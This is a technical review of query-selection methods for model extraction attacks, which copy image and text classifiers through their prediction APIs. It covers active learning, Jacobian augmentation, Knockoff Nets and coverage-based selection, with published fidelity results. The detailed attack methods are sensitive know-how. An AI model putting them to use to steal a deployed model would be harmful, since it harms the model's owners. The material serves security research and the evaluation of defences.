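|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 82.50% | 71.49% | 66.32% |
| 5,000 | 88.54% | 82.24% | 69.52% |
| 10,000 | 91.01% | 84.69% | 73.40% |
| 20,000 | 92.40% | 87.52% | 76.19% |
| 45,000 | 93.40% | 89.64% | 77.28% |

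A thousand original images produced a closer copy than 45,000 generated ones. About 5,000 images from CINIC-10 were needed to match 1,000 originals. Using more generated images did not always help. With the pretrained target, the same substitute's fidelity fell from 72.14% at 5,000 queries to 69.16% at 20,000, then rose to 74.00% at 45,000.

The CIFAR-10 column shows better results than most copiers could expect. The queries were the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, and a network usually classifies its own training images almost perfectly, so the copier received close to the original labels. Together with pretraining, this may explain why the substitute reached 95.29% accuracy, higher than the target's 93.61%. The CINIC-10 column is a more realistic guide for a copier who knows the task and collects images independently.

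Oliynyk and colleagues attribute part of the difference between the pools to complexity, and conclude that a copier does better with data more complex than the original than with simpler data. Substitutes' scores on held-out images from their own pool suggest that CINIC-10 was harder than CIFAR-10 and the generated images were much easier. But three pools are limited evidence, and the generated images differed from the photographs in more than difficulty. CIFAR-10 gave the best copies despite being easier than CINIC-10, so resemblance to the test images explains the ranking at least as well as complexity does.

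### What pretraining contributes

The advantage of 1,000 original images over 45,000 generated ones depended on whether the substitute was pretrained. It appeared in five of the six pairings of a target with a pretrained substitute, but in none of the three with SimpleNet, which was trained from scratch. SimpleNet needed 5,000 original images to beat 45,000 generated ones. The next table compares the fidelity of SimpleNet and the pretrained ResNet-18, again for the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch.

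| Pool | SimpleNet, 1,000 queries | ResNet-18, 1,000 queries | SimpleNet, 45,000 queries | ResNet-18, 45,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 51.01% | 82.50% | 91.41% | 93.40% |
| CINIC-10 | 41.62% | 71.49% | 85.98% | 89.64% |
| Generated images | 24.58% | 66.32% | 68.34% | 77.28% |

The pretrained network was ahead by 30 to 42 percentage points with 1,000 queries, but by only 2 to 9 points with 45,000. Not all of this lead comes from pretraining, because the two networks also differ in design. But the pattern makes sense if a pretrained network already has most of the features it needs and a few labels are enough to attach class names to them. A network that starts from scratch also has to learn the features from the queries.

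Pretraining the target also affected how well it could be copied. The SimpleNet substitute copied the ResNet-34 trained from scratch better than the pretrained one, and the gap grew as the pool became less suitable. At 45,000 queries, the gap was about 1 point with CIFAR-10, 4 with CINIC-10 and 17 with generated images. Earlier work, in which every substitute was pretrained, had found that targets trained from scratch were harder to copy. Oliynyk and colleagues reconcile the two findings by advising a copier to pretrain the substitute only if the target was pretrained. Their ResNet-18 results only partly fit this advice. With real photographs, the ResNet-18 substitute copied the pretrained target better, but that target was also the most accurate of the three, which by itself tends to raise fidelity. With generated images, the substitute copied the pretrained target better at 1,000 and 5,000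 queries but worse from 10,000 upwards.

The size of the substitute mattered less. When the target was the ResNet-34 trained from scratch and the queries were original images, a ResNet-18 substitute beat a ResNet-34 substitute by almost 4 points at 1,000 queries and trailed it by 0.1 points at 45,000. Many earlier papers had recommended a substitute at least as complex as the target. Oliynyk and colleagues suggest choosing it to suit the amount and difficulty of the copier's data instead, which has the advantage that the copier can inspect the data but usually not the target's design.

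### Selecting queries within a pool

Besides random selection, Oliynyk and colleagues tested three strategies. Each trains a substitute on a random sample, then uses it to find more queries over several rounds. Active learning picks images close to the substitute's decision boundaries and keeps those least similar to one another. Adversarial augmentation draws images at random and adds a copy of each, altered just enough to change the substitute's answer. The third strategy combines the two by using active learning to pick the images to alter.

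These are the fidelities for the generated pool, with the ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and a ResNet-18 substitute:

| Query budget | Random | Active learning | Adversarial augmentation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 66.32% | 68.24% | 65.83% | 65.44% |
| 5,000 | 69.52% | 72.66% | 70.46% | 74.20% |
| 10,000 | 73.40% | 78.55% | 76.24% | 75.72% |
| 20,000 | 76.19% | 78.79% | 76.48% | 77.88% |
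| 45,000 | 77.28% | – | 78.18% | 77.58% |

Active learning has no entry in the last row because at 45,000 queries it would select the whole pool. With 10,000 queries it did slightly better than random selection with 45,000. Across the three targets it raised fidelity by 1 to 5 points at budgets of 10,000 and 20,000, but at 1,000 and 5,000 it lowered fidelity in three of six cases. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that a substitute trained on a very small first sample cannot yet be used to identify useful images.

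The selection strategy made less difference when the pool was good. For the same target and substitute, the best results with CIFAR-10 and CINIC-10 were at most about 1.7 points above random selection. No strategy made up for a poor pool. The best score in the table, 78.79%, is below the 82.50% from 1,000 original images picked at random.

### Other tasks and larger images

All of this comes from one task, with images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten everyday classes that ImageNet covers well. The Knockoff Nets experiments, which used four other tasks and soft labels, give some reason to think that the advantage of well-matched queries extends beyond this task. In all four, the target's own training images produced a better substitute than 60,000 unrelated photographs, even though each training set was smaller than that, with only about 6,000 images for the bird classifier. Those substitutes were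 pretrained too, so neither study shows what happens when no suitable pretrained model exists.

Results with CINIC-10 may also overstate how well problem-domain data works. The dataset combines CIFAR-10 with ImageNet photographs reduced to the same size, so it is more closely related to the target's training data and the substitute's pretraining than an independently gathered collection would be.

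Oliynyk and colleagues did not test unrelated photographs, so the only comparison is with other papers on CIFAR-10 targets that return labels. Those papers report fidelities of 64% to 75% with 10,000 to 12,000 unrelated images. Oliynyk and colleagues reached 78.55% with generated images and 85.95% with CINIC-10, using 10,000 queries and their best selection strategies. At 30,000 queries, the published figures for unrelated photographs rise to between 78% and 84%, level with or above the generated images. Because the targets, substitutes and selection methods all differed, these numbers don't show whether unrelated photographs or generated pictures of the right classes make the better pool.

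## Choosing queries by what the substitute does not yet know

Random queries teach a substitute less as it improves, and active learning is a way of finding queries that are worth more. Researchers developed it to save human labelling work, by letting the model in training pick the examples that a person should label next. In an extraction, the target does the labelling. Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ActiveThief*, use this loop:

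1. Pick a random seed set from the query pool, send it to the target and record the answers.
2. Train the substitute on all the answers collected so far.
3. Run the substitute on every remaining input in the pool, and score each input by how much its label would probably teach the substitute.
4. Send the inputs with the best scores to the target.
5. Go back to step 2 until the budget runs out.

Scoring a hundred thousand images takes computing time but no queries, because only the copier's own model processes them. With a budget of 20,000 queries, Pal and colleagues used 4,000 for a random validation set and 2,000 for the random seed set, then chose the other 14,000 in ten rounds of 1,400. So 30% of the queries were random whichever scoring rule they used.

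### How much adaptive choice can save

Suppose a target takes one number between 0 and 1 and answers "no" below some threshold and "yes" above it. A copier who wants to find the threshold to within 0.001 can query 0.5 first. If the answer is "yes", the threshold lies in the lower half, and the next query is 0.25. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so ten queries narrow it to a width of 1/1,024. A copier who fixes all the queries in advance needs a grid of about 1,000 points. Only the two grid points on either side of the threshold are needed to locate it, but the copier can't know in advance which two they are.

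Bisection takes about log₂(1/ε) queries to reach a precision of ε, while a grid takes about 1/ε. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018) use the same example in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* and note that random sampling also needs on the order of 1/ε queries.

Most of this saving can disappear when the input has more dimensions. With two inputs, the boundary between "no" and "yes" is a curve in a square, and the copier has to locate it along its whole length. One way is to draw parallel lines across the square and bisect along each one. The table compares this with a grid of about a million points.

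| Dimensions | Precision | Queries on a grid | Queries by bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1,048,576 | 1,048,576 | 20 |
| 2 | 1/1,024 | 1,048,576 | 1,024 lines × 10 = 10,240 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1,048,576 | 262,144 lines × 2 = 524,288 |

Bisection saves queries in only one direction, and the copier must repeat it for every line. In ten dimensions it only halves the number of queries, and even a 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 dimensions.

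The table assumes that finding the boundary on one line gives no information about where it lies on the next, which is too pessimistic for most real classifiers. A halfspace is the opposite extreme. Its boundary is flat, so a few well-placed points determine all of it. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns a halfspace in d dimensions with about 2d log(1/ε) queries, while random sampling needs on the order of d/ε (the two results define the error ε slightly differently). For halfspaces, adaptive choice therefore keeps its advantage in high dimensions. A neural network's boundary is between these extremes, so neither calculation predicts how many queries a copier would save.

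A single wrong answer sends the bisection into the wrong half, where no later query will find the threshold. If each answer is wrong with probability 0.1, all ten are right only 35% of the time. Asking each question five times and taking the majority raises this to 92% and takes 50 queries, but it works only if the errors vary from one repetition to the next. Chandrasekaran and colleagues estimated the cost of copying halfspaces at Amazon's prices. Most cost $0.09 to copy when the service returned the model's true outputs, and $3.65 when it randomised some answers regardless of the input. The higher price is about forty times the lower one, but it is still unlikely to deter a copier.

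Image classifiers normally give the same answer to the same image, so this kind of noise is rare. But if the substitute is too simple to reproduce the target's boundary, no setting of its weights fits all the target's answers, and the ones it can't fit have the same effect as errors.

### Scores for uncertainty and disagreement

With images, a copier has no interval to bisect and relies on the substitute's own probabilities to judge which labels are hard to guess. Write pⱼ for the probability that the substitute gives to class j, and p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ for its highest and second-highest probabilities. Two common scores are

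Entropy = −Σⱼ pⱼ log₂(pⱼ)

Margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

The copier queries the inputs for which the substitute's predictions have the highest entropy or the lowest margin. The two scores can rank inputs differently, as three predictions over three classes show.

| Prediction | Entropy (bits) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| (0.50, 0.49, 0.01) | 1.07 | 0.01 |
| (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 1.57 | 0.10 |

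Neither score selects the first input. Entropy selects the third, where the substitute has not ruled out any class, and margin selects the second, where two classes are almost tied and a small change in the weights would alter the prediction. Margin is closer to bisection because it selects inputs on a boundary. Entropy tends to favour inputs that the substitute cannot classify at all, especially when there are many classes. With 43 classes, a prediction split evenly between two of them has an entropy of 1 bit, while one spread evenly over all 43 has 5.4 bits.

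High entropy may mean that the substitute needs more training, or that the input is a meaningless blur which no amount of training would make easier to classify. A committee of substitutes can help to separate the two. The copier trains M substitutes on the same answers, from different random starting weights for instance, and counts the number vⱼ that choose class j:

Vote entropy = −Σⱼ (vⱼ/M) log₂(vⱼ/M)

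If four substitutes all predict (0.40, 0.30, 0.30), they all vote for the first class and the vote entropy is zero. The entropy score would still rank the input highly, but the substitutes agree about how ambiguous it is, so they would probably learn little from its label. If two vote for the first class and one votes for each of the others, the vote entropy is 1.5 bits, and the label would show that at least two of them are wrong. Using four substitutes means training four models in every round, and they can still all be wrong in the same way because they learned from the same answers.

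A poor substitute gives unreliable scores under any of these formulas. If the seed set contains no frogs, the substitute may confidently label every frog a cat, and neither entropy nor margin will then select frogs to query. Oliynyk and colleagues suspected that this problem caused their mixed results at small budgets.

### Altering inputs to follow the substitute

Papernot's group had published a way of choosing queries with the help of the substitute in 2016, before Pal and colleagues applied active learning to large public pools. Their Jacobian-based augmentation makes new inputs instead of picking them from a pool. The Jacobian is a table of how much each of the substitute's outputs changes when each input value changes slightly. For an input x that the target has labelled, Papernot and colleagues take the row for that label, keep only the signs, and add a small step of size λ to every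 input value:

new input = x + λ · sign(J(x)[label of x])

Suppose an image has two pixels, both at 0.5, and the substitute's score for the target's label rises with the first pixel and falls with the second. With λ = 0.1, the new image has pixels of 0.6 and 0.4. The copier sends this image to the target, adds the image and the target's answer to the training set, retrains the substitute and repeats the process on the enlarged set. The new inputs lie in directions where the substitute's output changes, and the target's answers show whether the target's output changes there too.

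Each round doubles the number of inputs, so n starting inputs become n·2^ρ queries after ρ rounds. A hundred images become 6,400 queries in six rounds. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) limits this growth by switching, after σ rounds of doubling, to a random sample of κ new inputs per round. The total is then n·2^σ + κ(ρ − σ). With three rounds of doubling followed by three rounds of 400 new inputs, the same hundred images require 2,000 queries.

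The method alters every input, or a random sample of them, without scoring how uncertain the substitute is about each one. It also needs a starting set that resembles the target's data, such as hand-drawn digits. *A framework for the extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Pal, Gupta and colleagues, 2019), a preprint of the ActiveThief work, describes the resulting substitutes as crude, with low agreement with the target on test data. Papernot's group had designed the augmentation to produce adversarial examples that fool the target, not to achieve close agreement. However, Pal and colleagues report that their own substitutes, trained on photographs picked from a public pool, produced adversarial examples that fooled the target more often.

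### Extraction as a form of active learning

Model extraction can be formally described as a form of active learning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider a copier who knows which family of models the target belongs to, can submit any input, and receives only hard labels. For every target in the family, the copier must achieve an error of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, using no more than q queries. Active-learning researchers already knew this task as query synthesis, in which the learner creates its own inputs instead of choosing them from a pool. Any query-synthesis algorithm that succeeds with q queries can therefore extract the model with q queries, because the copier can run the algorithm and use the service's outputs as labels.

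Researchers can reuse existing active learning algorithms along with their guarantees, as Chandrasekaran and colleagues did for halfspaces and for decision trees with yes-or-no inputs. The guarantees do not extend to deep networks. Query synthesis also works better with a service than with a human labeller, because a person may be unable to say what an invented image shows, while a classifier returns a label for any image.

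For classifiers with curved boundaries, they tested a simple rule on kernel support vector machines, an older type of model that computes a number for each input and answers according to its sign. The copier trains a first substitute on uniformly random inputs. It then repeatedly generates a batch of random inputs, queries only the one for which the substitute's number is closest to zero, and retrains. This was 5 to 224 times as efficient as the adaptive method of Tramèr and colleagues, which searches for boundary points by bisection and spends several queries on each. Both methods are adaptive, so these figures don't show how much better the rule is than random selection.

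Querying one input at a time is practical for a small model, but a deep network takes too long to retrain after every answer. Someone copying a deep network therefore selects hundreds or thousands of inputs per round. If the pool contains fifty nearly identical photographs of one street, the substitute gives them nearly identical scores, and all fifty may enter the same batch, even though labeling one would have removed most of the uncertainty about the other 49. Some methods also select for diversity to address this.

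Always querying the most uncertain inputs also makes the training set unrepresentative. For decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees), Chandrasekaran and colleagues adapted importance-weighted active learning, which goes through the pool one input at a time and queries each with some probability. An input queried with probability 0.1 then counts ten times in training, to stand for similar inputs that the copier skipped. The method was as efficient as earlier attacks on decision trees, although those had used extra information about the path an input takes through the tree.

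### A policy that learns from the target's answers

Uncertainty scores are estimated before the target answers. Knockoff Nets (Orekondy et al.) instead uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different actions and repeats those that bring higher rewards. Each action is the choice of an image category from the pool, such as "boats". The program draws an image from that category, sends it to the target, computes a reward from the answer and adjusts how often it will choose the category again.

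One possible reward is the substitute's loss, which measures how badly its prediction fits the target's answer. *How to Steer Your Adversary* (2022) gives the usual formula for a target that returns probabilities yᵢ:

Loss = −Σᵢ yᵢ log f̂(x)ᵢ

With this reward, the program keeps returning to categories that the substitute gets wrong, including those where it is confidently wrong, which an entropy score would not detect. But the loss can be above zero even when the substitute matches the target exactly. If both output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), the loss is 1.16 bits, and if both output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), it is 0.16 bits. A category in which the target is uncertain therefore keeps producing rewards after the substitute has learned it perfectly.

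The policy needs a pool already sorted into categories. Pal and colleagues consider this a serious limitation, since a copier who collects images from the internet would have no such categories. The policy also chooses only the category, and draws images at random within a category such as "boats".

Later researchers have used Knockoff Nets both with and without the policy. *How to Steer Your Adversary*, which tests defences, leaves out the policy but still describes the attack as state of the art. It does so partly to avoid queries with an unusual pattern over time, so the omission is only weak evidence that the policy adds little. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* still used the adaptive version with a loss-based reward in 2026.

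### ActiveThief's comparison with random selection

Pal and colleagues tested several selection rules against random selection under the same conditions. The image pool held 100,000 small ImageNet photographs, and the text pool held about 80,000 sentences from Wikipedia articles. The targets returned only hard labels. Substitutes had the same design as their targets, and the image substitutes started from random weights so that pretraining would not affect the comparison. Budgets ranged from 10,000 to 30,000 queries in steps of 5,000.

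The table compares random selection with the entropy score, also called the uncertainty strategy. It reports fidelity in percent. The results for fashion items and question types come from the 2019 preprint. The last two columns summarise all five budgets.

| Target's task | Random, 10,000 | Entropy, 10,000 | Random, 30,000 | Entropy, 30,000 | Average gain (points) | Budgets where random was better |
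|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 91.64 | 94.64 | 97.36 | 97.38 | +1.2 | 1 of 5 |
| Fashion items | 62.36 | 71.18 | 71.57 | 82.63 | +7.7 | 0 of 5 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 63.75 | 63.36 | 76.82 | 76.75 | +0.1 | 3 of 5 |
| Traffic signs | 67.72 | 67.30 | 83.84 | 85.49 | −0.1 | 2 of 5 |
| Movie statements, positive or negative | 76.45 | 77.19 | 82.36 | 83.49 | +1.7 | 0 of 5 |
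| Longer movie reviews | 71.67 | 73.48 | 79.23 | 82.17 | +2.5 | 1 of 5 |
| News topics | 74.51 | 75.47 | 84.20 | 87.04 | +1.4 | 0 of 5 |
| Question types | 53.00 | 58.60 | 60.40 | 69.20 | +6.0 | 0 of 5 |

The gain depended heavily on the target. For fashion items, 10,000 queries chosen by entropy did about as well as 30,000 random ones. For everyday objects and traffic signs, entropy was no better than random selection on average. Perhaps random photographs rarely received some of the fashion labels, which left more uncertain cases for entropy selection to find, but the published results don't show whether this is the reason.

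Many of the smaller gains could be chance. Pal and colleagues report a single score for each setting, and these scores are noisy. On the longer movie reviews, the score for random selection fell from 78.79% with 15,000 queries to 74.70% with 20,000, although more data should not make a substitute worse. The question-type test set has about 500 sentences, so a score near 60% has a standard error of roughly 2 points. Differences of a point or two at a single budget are therefore weak evidence that one selection method is better, but the gains on fashion items are too large and consistent to dismiss as chance.

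A different rule did help on traffic signs. It uses DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change to an image that alters the substitute's answer. An image that needs only a tiny change lies close to one of the substitute's boundaries, so the copier queries the images that needed the smallest changes, sending the target the original images rather than the altered ones. Like margin, this rule selects images near boundaries, and on traffic signs it beat random selection at every budget, by 2.6 points on average. With 43 kinds of sign, the entropy rule may have used its queries on photographs that resembled none of them. Such outliers look informative because the substitute's predictions for them are very uncertain, but learning their labels may not help with any sign in the test set. But on everyday objects the DeepFool rule gained only 0.1 points on average, so choosing images by their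 distance to the boundary is not a reliable solution either.

Choosing queries by their distance to the boundary can fill a batch with near-duplicates. Pal and colleagues therefore narrowed the DeepFool rule's choices with a diversity rule called k-centre. The combination did better than the DeepFool rule alone in 10 of 15 image experiments.

The number of queries and the type of output the target returned affected the results as much as the selection rule did. With 10,000 queries on everyday objects, the best selection rule reached 64.20%, less than half a point above random selection, while 15,000 random queries reached 68.93%. When the target returned probabilities instead of labels, the best rule's score with 10,000 queries rose from 64.20% to 77.29% on everyday objects and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. No selection rule at that budget improved the score nearly as much on either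 target.

Adaptive selection also takes far more computing. Random selection needs one training run, but with ten rounds of adaptive selection, Pal and colleagues trained the substitute from scratch eleven times, each for up to 1,000 passes over the data. Doubling the number of rounds to 20 raised agreement on fashion items from 73.51% to 78.84%, but on everyday objects only from 64.20% to 64.23%. At Amazon's 2016 prices, another 10,000 random queries would have cost a dollar, probably less than the extra training. Adaptive selection becomes more worthwhile when a service limits the number of queries or charges much more for each one.

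### How strong a baseline random selection is

Since ActiveThief, the two have mostly been tested in separate papers under different conditions. *Marich* (2023), by Karmakar and Basu, for example, takes its queries from public data and aims for a substitute whose whole distribution of answers matches the target's. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues place it among the attacks that use unrelated images and need only hard labels. They also found that only a small fraction of published attacks can be compared fairly, because researchers give the copier different data, answers and knowledge of the target's design. A method may therefore report a higher score than ActiveThief only because it had a better pool of possible queries.

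*Beyond Labeling Oracles* (2023) takes this objection further by reasoning from extraction back to active learning. If the two tasks are the same, a method that copies a complex model with a few queries should also train one from a few human labels. Extraction papers have reported copying a small neural network with about a thousand queries and a fine-tuned BERT text classifier with about two thousand. Researchers in active learning report less impressive results in similar settings. The paper concludes that the apparent success of extraction comes mostly from the data that the copier starts with, and calls for more tests in which the copier starts with little or no data.

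The argument is persuasive for extractions that use original data and hard labels, but not for every case. The small network in the first example was probably one that Tramèr and colleagues copied by solving equations, using exact probabilities that no human labeller could supply. A target also labels more consistently than a group of people, and a copier can choose a substitute of the same design. Extraction can therefore be easier than ordinary active learning even without hidden help from the data.

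Direct tests from 2025 and 2026 are scarce. The one by Oliynyk and colleagues, which used generated images and a pretrained substitute, broadly agrees with ActiveThief. In that test, active learning usually gained a few points over random selection, but random selection did better at some budgets. A copier cannot easily find out in advance whether active learning will help, because measuring the gain means running the random extraction as well, which uses up the queries that selection was supposed to save.

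## Choosing queries to cover the input space

Uncertainty scores come from the substitute's own predictions, so they are low for inputs that the substitute classifies confidently but wrongly. A copier can guard against this by spreading the queries out so that every input is near a query. Coverage measures how well the queries achieve this spread, and it depends on how "near" is defined and which inputs matter.

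### Which inputs to cover

To measure coverage, a researcher chooses an embedding φ, which gives each input a position, and a test distribution, which says how often each kind of input occurs when someone uses the copy. For a set of queries S and a distance r, coverage is the probability that a random test input x lies within r of a query:

Coverage(S, r) = P(min over q in S of ‖φ(x) − φ(q)‖ ≤ r)

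Measured coverage depends on which inputs the queries are meant to cover and which embedding is used to compare them. A hundred photographs of garden birds may cover the inputs of a birdwatching app well but those of a seabird survey badly. If the embedding captures little except colour, a photograph of a brown owl may count as close to one of a sparrow, even though the target model labels them differently.

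Coverage of "all inputs" would need a test distribution over everything the target accepts. If every possible image had the same weight, almost all of the distribution would be noise. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with values scaled from 0 to 1, the Euclidean distance between two random images is about 22.6. After a million random queries, a new random image is still about 21.5 from the nearest one. The queries have covered almost nothing, and nobody would use the copy on such images anyway.

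### Regions that random queries miss

Suppose that one input in 1,000 in the pool comes from a region where the target behaves unusually, such as photographs taken at night. The probability that 1,000 random queries all miss it is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If night photographs make up 0.1% of the pool, a copier who samples at random needs 2,995 queries for a 95% chance of drawing at least one. If they are equally rare in the test distribution, missing them lowers fidelity by at most 0.1 percentage points. The loss can be larger if they are more common there, or if the pool has many rare regions. In a pool of 1,000 equally common regions, 1,000 random queries would miss about 368 of them, while a copier who could tell the regions apart could send one query to each.

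In *MeaeQ*, Dai, Lv and colleagues (2023) copied a hate-speech classifier by querying it with random sentences from Wikipedia. One label outnumbered the other by as much as 30 to 1, and at that ratio 191 queries contain about six examples of the rarer label. Substitutes trained on 191 random queries agreed with the target on 45.2% of test sentences, with almost no variation over ten runs. They had probably learned to give every sentence the same label.

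### Four ways to spread queries out

The main selection methods differ in what they minimise or maximise. Suppose a pool contains six inputs with one-dimensional embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 20, which form groups of three, two and one. If the copier can make three queries, there are 20 possible sets of inputs, of which 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 include one from each group. A random choice therefore reaches all three groups 30% of the time.

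K-centre selection minimises the covering radius, the distance from the worst-covered input to its nearest query:

δ(S) = max over i of (min over q in S of d(xᵢ, q))

Finding the best set is impractical for large pools, so copiers use a greedy method. They start with one input and repeatedly add the one farthest from those already chosen.

| Chosen so far | Distance from 1 | From 2 | From 10 | From 11 | From 20 | Next choice |
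|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 20 |
| 0, 20 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 9 | – | 10 |
| 0, 20, 10 | 1 | 2 | – | 1 | – | stop |

Every input is now within 2 of a query. An optimal set, such as 1, 10 and 20, has a covering radius of 1. The greedy method's covering radius is never more than twice the optimum, and in this example it is exactly twice.

K-centre selection is sensitive to outliers. If the pool also contained a corrupted image at 1,000, the greedy method would choose 0, 1,000 and 20, leaving the inputs at 10 and 11 with no query nearby. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) allowed one input in 10,000 to go uncovered and searched for a better solution than the greedy one. Choosing 5,000 images took six minutes instead of about two, and using the better solution raised accuracy slightly on one set of photographs.

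K-means clustering minimises the sum of squared distances from each input to the nearest of k centres:

Σᵢ min over j of ‖φ(xᵢ) − cⱼ‖²

The copier sets k to the number of queries and then:

1. Places k centres, for example on random inputs.
2. Assigns every input to its nearest centre.
3. Moves each centre to the mean of the inputs assigned to it.
4. Repeats steps 2 and 3 until the centres stop moving.
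5. Queries the real input closest to each centre.

On the six inputs, the best centres are 1, 10.5 and 20, so the copier queries 1, 20 and either 10 or 11. A bad choice of starting centres can lead to a worse result. Centres that start at 0, 1 and 2 settle at 0, 1.5 and 13.7, which leaves the input at 20 a distance of 9 from the nearest query, 11. Because every input adds to the sum, k-means places more centres where the pool is dense, whereas density does not affect k-centre's choices.

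Facility location, named after the problem of siting warehouses near customers, minimises the total distance instead of the largest:

Σᵢ min over q in S of d(xᵢ, q)

A greedy copier adds the input that reduces this total most. For the first query, 2 and 10 tie with a total of 38. If the copier takes 10, it next adds 1, which reduces the total to 13, and then 20, which reduces it to 3. The greedy k-centre choice of 0, 10 and 20 leaves a total of 4. A single outlier has less influence here than in k-centre selection, because its distance is only one term in a sum. Many versions maximise total similarity instead of minimising distance. If the similarities are non-negative, the greedy method reaches at least 63% of the best possible total.

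A determinantal point process draws a set at random and makes sets of dissimilar inputs more likely. The probability of a set is proportional to the determinant of its table of similarities:

P(S) ∝ det(L_S)

If two inputs have similarity s to each other and 1 to themselves, the determinant of their similarity matrix is 1 − s². Near-duplicates with s = 0.99 have a determinant of 0.02, while a pair with s = 0.1 has a determinant of 0.99, so a determinantal point process is about 50 times as likely to draw the second pair. A copier can also give each input a usefulness score u, such as the entropy of its predicted labels. The determinant for a pair then becomes u₁²u₂²(1 − s²), which favours inputs that have uncertain predictions and differ from each other. The determinant doesn't depend on how close the chosen inputs are to the rest of the pool, so a diverse set may still represent the pool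 poorly.

Oliynyk and colleagues tabulate 44 papers on copying image classifiers. Eight use active learning, including ActiveThief, which uses a k-centre rule, and one uses cluster-based selection. The table has no entries for facility location or determinantal point processes, so there is little evidence about how well either works for extraction.

### The core-set bound

A core-set is a small subset on which a model can train almost as well as on the full data. Sener and Savarese used this idea to justify k-centre selection. They proved that, for a pool of n inputs and C classes, with probability at least 1 − γ,

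|average loss on the pool − average loss on the queries| ≤ δ(λ_ℓ + λ_η L C) + √(L² ln(1/γ) / 2n)

Here δ is the covering radius. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The pool inputs and their labels are independent draws from one distribution.
- The loss is at most L, and changes by at most λ_ℓ per unit of distance.
- The probability of each class changes by at most λ_η per unit of distance.
- The trained model has zero loss on every query.

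If every input is close to a query, and neither the labels nor the loss can change much over a short distance, a model that fits the queries cannot be badly wrong on other inputs. The formula does not include the number of queries, so another query improves the bound only if it reduces the covering radius.

The bound is too loose to predict a substitute's error. With n = 50,000, L = 1 and γ = 0.05, the second term is only 0.005. With ten classes and both rates of change equal to 1, the first term is 11δ, which is already useless at a radius of 0.1. Real networks can be far worse. Sener and Savarese's formula for the loss of a convolutional network is

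λ_ℓ = (√(C − 1) / C) · α^(number of layers)

where α is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any unit. With ten classes, 16 layers and α = 2, this comes to about 19,700. They point out that scaling the weights down can make α as small as desired without changing any predicted label. But that also makes the model's probabilities more even, and its loss on the queries is then no longer zero.

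Extraction also breaks some of the theorem's assumptions. A target that returns hard labels jumps from one class to another at its decision boundaries, so no finite λ_η holds there. The bound also applies only to the average loss on the pool, so even perfect coverage of a pool of furniture photographs doesn't bound the substitute's error on birds. The theorem is a reason to try k-centre selection, but experiments are needed to measure its value.

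### Results from extraction studies

Pal and colleagues tested greedy k-centre selection in the same experiments as the entropy score. They measured distance between the substitute's probability vectors, so two photographs that look nothing alike count as duplicates if the substitute gives them the same prediction. Distance is greatest between confident predictions of different classes, so the rule tends to first select inputs whose predicted classes are missing from its earlier choices.

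They also combined k-centre with DeepFool, which finds inputs close to the substitute's boundaries. With a budget of 20,000 queries, they shortlisted the 20,000 unqueried images closest to a boundary in each round, then picked 1,400 of them by k-centre. The table gives the average gain in fidelity over random selection, in percentage points, for budgets from 10,000 to 30,000. The combined rule has no entries for text because DeepFool is hard to adapt to words.

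| Target's task | Entropy | K-centre | DeepFool and k-centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | +1.2 | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Fashion items | +7.7 | +9.9 | +12.0 |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | +0.1 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Traffic signs | −0.1 | +3.3 | +3.2 |
| Movie statements | +1.7 | +2.1 | – |
| Longer movie reviews | +2.5 | +3.3 | – |
| News topics | +1.4 | +1.0 | – |
| Question types | +6.0 | +7.4 | – |

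K-centre beat random selection in 38 of 40 comparisons, and entropy did in 33. On traffic signs, where entropy gained nothing, k-centre gained 3.3 points, perhaps because searching for missing classes helps more when there are 43 classes in total. The combined rule had the highest fidelity in 13 of the 20 image experiments, but on average it improved on k-centre only for digits and fashion items, so selecting for uncertainty as well as coverage did not reliably help.

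Dai and colleagues worked with much smaller query budgets. They filtered Wikipedia sentences with a language model that predicts whether one statement follows from another, keeping those that supported a description such as "This is a movie review." They then ran k-means on embeddings of these sentences and queried the target with the sentence nearest each cluster centre. The targets and substitutes were BERT models, and the targets returned only labels. The table shows average fidelity over ten runs, in percent.

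| Target's task | Queries | Random | Entropy | Filter and k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 191 | 45.2 | 53.2 | 75.8 |
| Hate speech | 574 | 47.7 | 78.7 | 81.0 |
| Short movie reviews | 201 | 67.8 | 74.1 | 82.5 |
| Short movie reviews | 536 | 78.6 | 82.8 | 86.5 |
| Long movie reviews | 120 | 53.4 | 56.3 | 65.3 |
| Long movie reviews | 320 | 63.2 | 72.6 | 79.9 |
| News topics | 360 | 75.9 | 76.3 | 81.9 |
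| News topics | 960 | 82.3 | 84.0 | 85.3 |

Some of these differences may come from training rather than selection. A second random baseline, which drew its queries over several rounds, scored 81.1% with 360 news queries, almost as high as the full method. The gains on hate speech are too large for this explanation.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of relevance from that of coverage, because only the new method used the filter. When Dai and colleagues removed each part of the method in turn, they found that the filter helped at every budget. Clustering helped less as the budget grew, partly because the filtered pool stays the same size and a copier who can query all of it has no selection to make.

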